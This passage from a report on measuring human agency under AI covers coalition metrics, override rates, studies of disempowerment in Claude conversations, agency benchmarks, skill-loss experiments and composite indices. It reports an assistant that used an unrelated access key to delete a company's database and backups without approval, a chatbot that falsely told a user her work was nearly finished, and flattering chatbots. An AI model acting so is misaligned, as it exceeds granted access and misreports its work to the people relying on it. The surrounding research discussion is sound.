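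The composition metric can also exaggerate a loss of human agency. Suppose two committee members are ill and send AI systems that vote exactly as they would have voted. The metric would count two AI members and only one all-human minimal coalition, even though all five people would have as much influence as before.

An assessor would therefore have to check how closely an AI member follows the wishes of the person it represents. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) contains a possible measure, which compares how likely the person and the AI are to choose each available action. The measure is 0 if their probabilities are identical and rises towards 1 as they diverge. Two thresholds separate agreement from disagreement. Between them, the measure gives the probability that the person acts instead of the AI, so at 0.3 the person would act 30% of the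 time. But close agreement is reassuring only if the person formed her opinions independently, because the two will also agree if she gets her opinions from the AI.

An AI member that represents a whole neighbourhood must also combine the preferences of residents who want different things. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* cites Baum's argument that any rule for combining people's preferences is a moral choice by the system's designer. The designer would therefore have some influence over the budget even if the system followed the rule faithfully.

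Outside formal committees, it may be unclear who belongs to the deciding group. In an eviction, software might recommend the order and a clerk might sign it, while a manager could stop it and a judge could hear an appeal. If the manager never looks at the orders and most tenants cannot afford to appeal, the software and the clerk may be enough to evict someone. An assessor who relied on the official procedure would count the manager and the judge as safeguards, even though they rarely intervene.

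### Override rates and other practical signs

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests some signs that institutions could record without listing every coalition: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to make decisions, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He gives no figures for these signs. He considers the trend more important than any single decision to delegate.

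A falling override rate can have opposite explanations. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and a clerk catches 80 of the errors. If she never rejects a correct recommendation, her override rate is 8%. A year later, it has fallen to 1.6%. The software may have improved and now make only 20 errors, of which she still catches 80%, or 16. Or it may still make 100 errors, and she now catches only 16 because she has stopped checking carefully.

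The town could tell the difference by adding 50 deliberately wrong recommendations and making sure that none she approved took effect. She would catch about 40 if she were still as attentive as she was originally, but about 8 if she had stopped checking carefully. The result would not show whether she felt free to reject a recommendation that her manager supported.

The time available is easier to measure. A clerk who reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the town gives her 800, she has 36 seconds. Her official authority is the same, but she has much less opportunity to use it.

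An AI system's authority can be wider in practice than on paper. The Washington Stand describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company whose AI assistant ran into a login error. The assistant found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and all the backups. It did this in nine seconds, without asking anyone for approval. The company eventually recovered its database. Override rates would not have helped an assessor here, because nobody had a chance to object. The assessor would have needed to check what the assistant could access as well as which tasks it had.

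### Human participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include coalition composition among its measures of AI risk.

The effect would depend on the wording of the requirement. Suppose the budget committee has three AI members and two people, and the town decides that every majority must include at least one person. The two people can now block any proposal by voting together, but they still need an AI member's vote to pass one, such as a proposal to fund a library. To let people pursue their own goals, the town would have to make at least one all-human coalition decisive.

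Such requirements also need enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts make this kind of human involvement impossible to sustain. A town that dismissed most of its clerks could still require a human signature on every eviction order, but each remaining clerk would have more orders to sign and less time to read each one.

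Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track the membership of decisive coalitions over time and to test whether they could restore human decision-making. That would require people who have the right expertise and know how the institution works, as well as working procedures for discussing a decision. The town could test this by switching off its budget software for a month and seeing whether the staff could produce a workable draft.

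Organisations do not always plan to monitor even how an AI system performs, which is easier to check than who really makes the decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is very small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

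RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux wants to assess models in different decision-making contexts, and the committee example supports that approach. The same model could advise one council, hold a seat on another and write the shortlist for a third, so testing the model alone could not show how much influence people would keep.

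## Measuring agency in people who use AI

Counting coalitions shows who can decide a collective choice, but people also use AI on their own, to write to a partner, practise fractions or decide whether to leave a job. Several recent studies try to measure how this affects their agency, or at least how they feel about it.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

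They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values. Suppose a resident of the imaginary town wants to comment on a plan to clear a forest. An AI assistant might tell her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a comment that misstates her opinion, and she might send it because she is in a hurry.

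This differs from agency loss. The resident may still be able to write her own comment, so her capacity has not necessarily fallen. If she knows the facts and writes what she thinks, she is situationally empowered even if the council ignores every comment.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation could distort her beliefs if the assistant confirms a delusion, her value judgements if she leaves moral questions to the assistant, and her actions if she has it make decisions that depend on her values.

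Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only on the severe cases. Haiku wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

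Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates in the middle column come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. It counts people who, for example, acted on a conspiracy theory or said they regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues think the column probably understates the true rates, since few people return to a chatbot to tell it their regrets.

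Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. A chart in Anthropic's summary gives somewhat higher figures for the first three topics (9.5%, 5.6% and 6.2%), so the rates are best treated as approximate. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use Claude for, and it would fall if software development made up a larger share of conversations, even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

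Users usually asked for this kind of help. Some repeatedly asked what to text a romantic interest, and Claude wrote the messages and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who regretted sending such messages wrote things like "it wasn't me".

### Why user ratings are a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10% of these conversations. It also rose within the topics where it was already most common, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain the whole increase.

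The cause could still be a change in who gives ratings. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about mistakes, and emotional conversations will make up more of the sample. People may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their problems.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But ratings stayed above average when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. This supports Boudreaux's warning that a loss of agency may feel like a convenience. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a similar finding from another study, in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more often than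 other people did, and users trusted and preferred them.

Developers train AI models on people's preferences, which could teach the models to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. The training they tested did not seem to make the problem worse, but it did not correct it either.

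The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people delegate more to AI than to a friend they ask what to text, or whether AI distorts beliefs more than a horoscope does. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether the same person became more dependent over months. They recommend interviews and randomised trials to fill these gaps.

### People who feel more capable

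Interviews with regular users give a more favourable picture. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants used a chatbot every day and kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices. In each country, the researchers also interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, to check the participants' accounts against what that person had noticed.

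The most common experience was feeling more able to shape one's own life. Beacock and colleagues distinguish gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. For example, a parent in Singapore knew nothing about the autism services their son needed. After using AI to learn about the subject, the parent felt better able to judge the specialists' expertise.

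Many users valued these gains more than accuracy. An American business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her the work was almost finished. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using AI because she felt it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, partly by helping her recognise that she was in a religious cult and leave it.

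Some people reported no gain. A young man in Singapore who used AI only to look things up said he had always felt in control of his life. An American woman with little confidence in her own writing got stuck revising emails with a chatbot and then blamed herself for the wasted time. Several people who felt more capable worried that they were losing the ability to think for themselves.

The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One woman in New York, who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues found higher disempowerment potential among vulnerable users, and they treat an assistant telling somebody to leave a partner as a warning sign. The same conversation could therefore count as a gain in one study and a risk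 in the other. To find out which is right, a researcher would have to ask the woman a year later whether she still thinks that leaving was her own decision and a good one.

The interviews cannot show whether all the gains were real or whether AI caused them. Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who already used a chatbot every day, which left out those who had tried one and given up. Google, which sells AI products, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. But the findings are a good reason not to treat heavy use as evidence of lost agency.

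### Testing the assistants

Another approach tests whether AI systems behave in ways that support people's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants for six such behaviours. The AI model GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. They sent these to 25 models and averaged the scores.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
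|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value before a common one, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Makes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
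| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores each reply by deducting points from ten, with a minimum score of zero. In the learning test, a reply loses seven points for giving the full solution and four for asking no guiding questions. In one example, a statistics student asks why adding variables to her model worsens a measure of its fit. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked what she noticed scored ten, while one that only explained the reason scored zero.

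No developer's models scored best on every measure. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% for deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8% for those of Elon Musk's xAI. But Anthropic's models had the lowest score of any developer's, 25.1%, for avoiding value manipulation, because they tended to steer users with unusual values away from those values. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. However, the latest models scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, which 12 older models almost never did.

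The newest models in these results are GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. The results do not cover any model from 2026, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which people used in about 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

The scores also depend on disputed judgements about what agency requires. An experienced user may want a quick answer and find clarifying questions a nuisance, and an adult may freely choose a chatbot as a companion. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge both objections and ask developers not to treat the scores as a target. To compare o3's scores with human opinion, they had 468 people rate 900 replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, so people differ a great deal about which replies support agency.

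Each test is a single message and reply with no real user, so a high score for encouraging learning doesn't show that anybody learns more.

### What people can do without the AI

Experiments can measure capacity more directly by taking the AI away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and about half of them could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

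A flaw in the design may explain part of that gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The gap in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be due to chance.

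How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had performed about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

A session of about 15 minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions. More likely, the people without AI had just practised, whereas the others had practised less or had become used to instant answers. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had used AI did worse without it in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. But the researchers did not pay participants for correct answers in the fraction experiments, and people may try harder when the result matters to them.

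*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends testing people without AI after a delay, on both familiar and new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues tested people without AI, but with no delay and only on similar problems. The experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. Participants asked for more help with logic puzzles when it cost them less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone.

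AI can also help people learn. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced this harm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class.

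Evidence about skills built up over years is weaker. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this type of AI did not improve detection.

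Losses may depend on who uses AI as well as how they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Most users' skills grew more slowly where their practice records showed stronger signs of AI use. The study found no such slowdown among users who appeared on the team lists of two elite competitions. Those competitions ban AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more instead of less.

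People can also defer to AI while keeping the ability to judge for themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people who could consult an AI almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though most of its advice was wrong. When the researchers paid them for accuracy, they consulted the AI less, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance somewhat more often. The paper concludes that AI had affected people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. Better incentives might then restore some of that willingness, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover.

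In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that people relearn lost skills much faster than they first learned them, but that a pilot or surgeon may not have time to relearn in an emergency. They call the evidence of skill loss "convergent rather than conclusive". They also predict that people may eventually experience their dependence on AI as a preference, and so have little wish to recover the skill. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data to test this prediction.

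### When everyone gains and the group loses

None of these studies measures whether people can still influence an employer, a government or a market. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, a town's residents might have only honest and helpful conversations with AI while their council stops listening to them because it no longer needs their taxes. Conversely, people can forget how to do arithmetic without losing any control over their government.

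Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI also distorts its users' judgements, a growing share of the economy's work could reflect values that nobody holds. They have not tested this.

The people Beacock and colleagues interviewed themselves noticed a difference between personal and collective influence. They reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in other parts of life, and generally did not feel that AI helped them influence government, the labour market or technology. A German actor who used AI every day said "I can't stop it" about its effects on society.

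Suppose 100 people apply to the same employer, which will interview ten of them, and a letter written with AI is twice as likely to succeed as one written without it. If only one applicant uses AI, her chance of an interview rises from 10% to about 20%. If everyone uses it, each has a 10% chance again. Nobody can then safely stop, because anyone who did would have only about a 5% chance. All 100 may still feel more capable, because their letters are better and took less time to write.

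So far, the applicants as a group have neither gained anything nor lost any influence. Now suppose that 30 of them want to work part-time. In the past, they said so in their letters, and the employer began to offer part-time jobs. The AI advises each of them to leave the request out because it could keep her from getting an interview. This is good advice for any one applicant, but if all 30 follow it, the employer never learns what they want and has no reason to change the jobs it offers.

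One person's gain can also reduce someone else's influence. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) mentions that parents might lose influence if AI takes over helping their children with homework.

To detect the loss, a researcher would have to study the employer over several years and check whether the jobs it offers still change when applicants want something different. A survey of the 100 applicants would miss the loss, as would an index that added up their answers. Coalition metrics would also miss it, because applicants never had a vote on the employer's decisions.

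## Combining different definitions, units and timescales

A survey of AI users, a count of coalitions and a national labour share each measure part of human agency. Combining them into an overall judgement is difficult because the researchers who produced them studied different things, in different units and over different periods, and disagree about what counts as good evidence.

### One word for several things

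Suppose the imaginary town replaces a bus driver with a self-driving bus. Her pension is larger than her old wage, so an economist records a gain. She can still vote and complain to the council, so a political scientist finds no change in her rights. An anthropologist learns that drivers used to notice when an elderly passenger stopped turning up, and that the former driver misses being relied on. A researcher who counts decisive coalitions records no change, because she never had a vote on the bus routes. All four are right, and they would contradict one another only if each claimed to have measured her agency.

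Writers on AI also define agency in different ways. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as people's ability to control, intervene in and make informed decisions about the direction of the world around them, "starting from the work that they do". The definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes the ability to shape a fulfilling life. A woman who runs her own department but sees no way to a life she wants would have agency under the first definition but lack part of it under the second. Even within military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

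Research on cooperation helps explain how people can work together without noticing such differences. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how amateur collectors, trappers, biologists and administrators built up a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, without agreeing on what the work was for. They relied on "boundary objects", such as specimens, maps and standard forms, which each group could use for its own purposes. "Human agency" can be a boundary object at a workshop, since everyone can use the term while keeping their own meaning. This lets participants start a conversation, but it becomes a problem when someone tries to combine their results.

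The Toolbox Project, which began at the University of Idaho, tries to reveal hidden disagreements within research teams. Members rate how far they agree with statements on questions such as whether research can be free of values, and then discuss their ratings. A team studying agency could rate the statement "A person who willingly hands over a decision has lost agency". An economist who infers what people want from what they choose would probably disagree. A political scientist might agree if the person could not take the decision back.

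### Units, timescales and evidence

Researchers who share a definition may still use units that can't be converted into each other. *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2026), a study of misinformation, describes two political indices. The Economist's democracy index combines 60 indicators into a score from 0 to 10, and a United Nations index of citizens' online participation in government runs from 0 to 1. Dividing the democracy score by ten would put both on the same scale, but 0.6 on one would still not represent the same amount of influence as 0.6 on the other.

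Money is a more familiar common unit. One respondent in the expert survey reported losses of more than $10,000 by 2025 from uses of AI that eroded agency. But money measures the harm that follows from losing agency, so this method would miss any loss of agency that did not make people poorer.

It is also easy to draw conclusions about one level of society from evidence about another. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that patterns in a study of 299 British employees might be early, small-scale signs of gradual disempowerment. They might be, but employees who rely heavily on AI would still have their bargaining power if their firm could not operate for a day without them.

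Timescales differ even more. Statistical agencies publish labour's share of output every quarter, whereas Andersen and Ross needed decades of data to detect an effect of oil on democracy. If people's influence fell by 1% a year, it would be 26% lower after thirty years but only 3% lower after three, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. An economist with three years of data might therefore see no clear change, while a historian with thirty years of records would see a serious decline.

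Sahoo's paper on policy myopia covers both extremes of timescale, describing AI systems that make purchasing decisions in microseconds and democracies that lose their substance over thirty years. To connect the two, an assessor would need to know how the fast decisions accumulate into the slow change. Waiting for better data is also a problem, because by the time researchers have followed a group of children for twenty years, nobody will be using the AI systems those children grew up with.

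Disciplines also accept different kinds of evidence. An economist may dismiss a case history, such as one of Japan's refusal of firearms, as an anecdote. A historian may find a causal estimate, such as one of the effect of facial recognition on unrest in China, too narrow to matter. Both may doubt a formal model, such as Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation, until somebody tests it against data on real people.

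Duvenaud made a sharper complaint in his interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that most economists build models in which machines end up complementing human workers and seem unable to imagine anything else. Korinek, Suh and Restrepo are clear exceptions. Other economists could reply that they have data on machines that complement people but none on machines that surpass people at everything. Jedlička has a different complaint. He wants to see the social mechanisms that would produce or prevent each step.

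An assessor can't combine findings just by counting how many support a claim, because some may share a weakness. Suppose a causal estimate, a case history and a model all support the claim that competition forces states to adopt AI. If the case history and the model both depend on the assumption that rivals cannot make agreements, together they add less support than two findings that don't share an assumption.

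### How much influence people have now

Measuring a loss of agency requires a baseline, and nobody has established one. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack an external reference point for judging how well many social systems serve people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but uses the scale only for orientation. It does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

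Political scientists disagree about how much influence American voters have. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and reported in 2014 that average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans wanted the same thing in about nine cases out of ten, so average citizens usually got their way whether or not they caused the result. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens have little political influence left to lose to AI, but the critics' point leaves open whether they have a lot or just happen to agree with affluent people.

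The choice of baseline year also affects the assessment. In 1900, almost no country let women vote in national elections, so a future in which everyone had lost some influence to AI might still look like progress compared with that year.

### What the proposed indicators would show

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for whole societies, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. They consider distinguishing AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence an open research problem, and it affects all of these indicators.

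**AI's share of GDP** would rise if AI systems did more of the work, but it also depends on prices. Suppose software does the work of ten of the town's clerks for $500,000 a year, and competition then cuts the price to $50,000. Spending on AI falls by 90%, but the town depends on the software as much as before. Electricity similarly accounts for a small part of GDP, but very little works without it. A rising share can also be harmless if the extra output comes from new services and people can still decide how to use them.

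**AI-made corporate decisions** are easier to count in some fields than in others. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring what fraction of software releases and repairs AI tools initiate, and how often people override them. A higher fraction would not show who had lost influence. If a company's AI followed the shareholders' policy more faithfully than its managers did, the managers would lose influence and the shareholders would gain it. For finance, the paper suggests checking whether trades and loans become irreversible before anyone has properly reviewed them. This is a better measure because it comes close to testing whether people could still get a different result.

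Measuring **human-made content** requires deciding who made what. A teenager who uses AI to produce a film she has imagined for years has gained agency, but her film would count against human influence if the assessor classed it as mainly AI-made. A news site that published only human writing would count towards human influence, even if software decided which articles people saw.

**Complexity of legislation** is meant to show whether people can still understand their laws. Tax codes grew long well before AI, partly because lobbyists asked for exceptions and lawmakers tried to treat unusual cases fairly. A simple law might also be more worrying than a complex one. Everyone could read a one-sentence act that let an AI system set the tax rate, but the act would take that decision away from them.

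*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the cultural indicators in more detail and proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index with four parts: who produces popular culture, who selects what reaches an audience, how much time people spend with each other compared with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Two of the paper's formulas show how a score can change for the wrong reason.

The participation score is the time people spend with other people divided by all the time they spend interacting with people or AI. If a man who sees friends for two hours a day starts spending another hour with a chatbot, his score drops from 1 to 0.67, even though he sees his friends as much as before. The diversity score is the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1. If the variety of AI-made culture stays at 3 units while that of human-made culture falls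 from 4 to 3, the score rises from 0.75 to 1. Sahoo recognises this danger and wants citizens' assemblies to recalibrate the minimum score if human culture becomes less diverse.

Sahoo also recognises that a community might knowingly choose more AI in its culture and so lower its own score. Anthropologists would point out that societies differ in which choices they want to make for themselves. Sahoo would respect the community's decision but preserve the means to reverse it, and he admits that this leaves a tension.

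### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Some of Kulveit's co-authors have planned a more direct measure. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index with Kulveit and others. They wanted to turn vague claims (for example, that people will be unable to advocate for their own interests) into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters could answer. Critics could then disagree by making a forecast instead of writing a paper.

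Nobody appears to have published an index of disempowerment. In July 2026, Metaculus listed only three indexes, which covered the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy.

The democracy index described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* suggests how a disempowerment index might work. It is a collection of forecasting questions, and it rises when the forecast probabilities rise. For example, 86 people had given a 3.5% chance that a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Anyone can inspect the questions, and no small group of experts controls the answers. But Astral Codex Ten counted 153 questions, while Metaculus's list shows 40, and an index is hard to compare over time if its questions change. Another limitation is that a disempowerment index of this kind would measure what forecasters expect to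 happen rather than how much influence people have today.

Duvenaud said that good questions are hard to find. He had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting. But it might also mean that doctors had found better treatments. He thinks that beneficial and harmful changes can look similar until late, and compared people to a turkey whose farmer feeds it every day until the day he kills it. He also thinks that one of the main obstacles is defining what it means for a group to have agency.

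A measure that matters can also become a target. Duvenaud gives the example of measuring whether more than 10% of GDP goes to humans. Hybrids of people and AI might claim to deserve to count as human, and if they succeeded, the share could stay high while ordinary people received very little.

One of Kulveit's co-authors later listed the work that remains. Researchers would have to choose a representative set of indicators, allow for important things they cannot measure, and find ways to act on the results without encouraging people to game the indicators. They would also have to present the findings to governments, which may benefit from reducing human influence. The co-author called this the project they most wished they could do but were making no effort to pursue.

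### One number from three scores

Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and could score human influence in each sector from 0 to 1. Society A scores 0.9 in the economy, 0.9 in the state and 0.1 in culture. Society B scores 0.6 in all three. The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root.

| Way of combining the scores | Society A | Society B |
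|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score only | 0.10 | 0.60 |

People in A have more influence by the arithmetic mean and less by the other two methods. The data are the same in every row, so the ranking depends on a judgement about whether influence in one sector can replace influence in another.

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in the economy always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in culture. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. If A's cultural score doubled to 0.2, the society could lose half its economic influence, from 0.9 to 0.45, with no change in its overall score. If only the lowest score counts, gains in other sectors cannot make up for the weakest one.

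People who control the state can tax AI companies and share out the money, so political influence can plausibly replace some economic influence. It is harder to see what could replace influence over culture. If AI shaped most of what the people in A wanted, they might use their firm control of the economy and the state to pursue goals that they had hardly formed for themselves. Sahoo makes a similar argument, calling cultural loss self-concealing because people use their culture to judge whether they have lost anything. This is a reason to prefer B, but also to distrust both means, because they treat every pair of sectors alike.

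Smaller technical choices can change the ranking too. With the arithmetic mean, A stays ahead only if culture receives less than 37.5% of the weight, which is only slightly more than the 33.3% it gets under equal weights. Sahoo, whose index is a weighted arithmetic mean, wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights. This would make the value judgement public, but two countries could then rank A and B differently on identical data. With the geometric mean, the ranking depends on where each scale starts. If researchers moved the zero of the cultural scale down by 0.3, A would score 0.4 for culture and B 0.9, and the two societies would tie at 0.69.

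The United Nations Development Programme faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, so that a high score in one could no longer fully make up for a low score in another. But this replaced one questionable trade-off with another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula implied a far lower money value for an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones.

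Missing data can distort scores more than either formula does. *Configurations, not thresholds* (2026), a study of economic development, uses the common method of averaging whatever components of an index are available for a country in a given year. If researchers did this for society A and had no data on culture, its score would rise to 0.9. The study also standardises its components, which usually means expressing each country's figure relative to the others. If researchers did that separately for every year, a loss of influence that affected all countries equally, as gradual disempowerment might, would leave every score unchanged.

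An average of present scores cannot show whether a loss is permanent, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the level of influence separately from the chance of restoring it. For example, two societies could both score 0.3 for influence, one because it had just lost a war and the other because nobody remembered how to govern without AI, yet their chances of recovery could differ.

### Dashboards and causal diagrams

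A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them. It would make A's weakness in culture obvious without anyone having to decide how much culture is worth in units of economic influence. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, presents itself as a collection of such indicators for the economy, culture and society. But its subject is AI's influence, which can grow without people's influence shrinking. If a town's residents use AI to win more of their appeals against the council, both the residents and AI may have more influence than before.

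Readers of a dashboard still have to combine the indicators themselves, and they may concentrate on whichever one supports what they already believed. Adding indicators also makes a false alarm more likely. If each indicator has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 19% with four indicators and 64% with twenty. Sahoo's proposal would have this problem, because a large enough fall in any one of its four parts triggers an official review even if the average is steady.

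Researchers can use a shared causal diagram to combine explanations instead of scores. They draw a box for each quantity, such as labour's share of income or the government's dependence on taxpayers, and an arrow wherever one affects another. They label each arrow with the evidence for the effect, its direction and how long it takes. Economists can then work on one arrow and political scientists on the next, each in their own units, as long as one group can use the other's result.

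The diagram shows that what one discipline measures is often not what another needs. Economists predict labour's share of income, but the research on oil states concerns where governments get their money. Tax law connects the two. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%. If labour receives 60% of all income, workers provide 75% of the revenue. If labour's share falls to 20%, they provide 33%. With equal tax rates, they would provide 60% and then 20%. Political scientists therefore can't use the economists' forecast until somebody has studied taxation.

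Standard causal diagrams cannot contain loops, so to show people using wealth to gain political power that then increases their wealth, researchers have to draw separate boxes for each year, and the diagram can become too crowded to read. An arrow based on one case history also looks the same as one based on a large experiment unless someone marks the difference. Because a diagram gives no total, researchers cannot use it to rank one society against another.

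### The precedent of climate assessment

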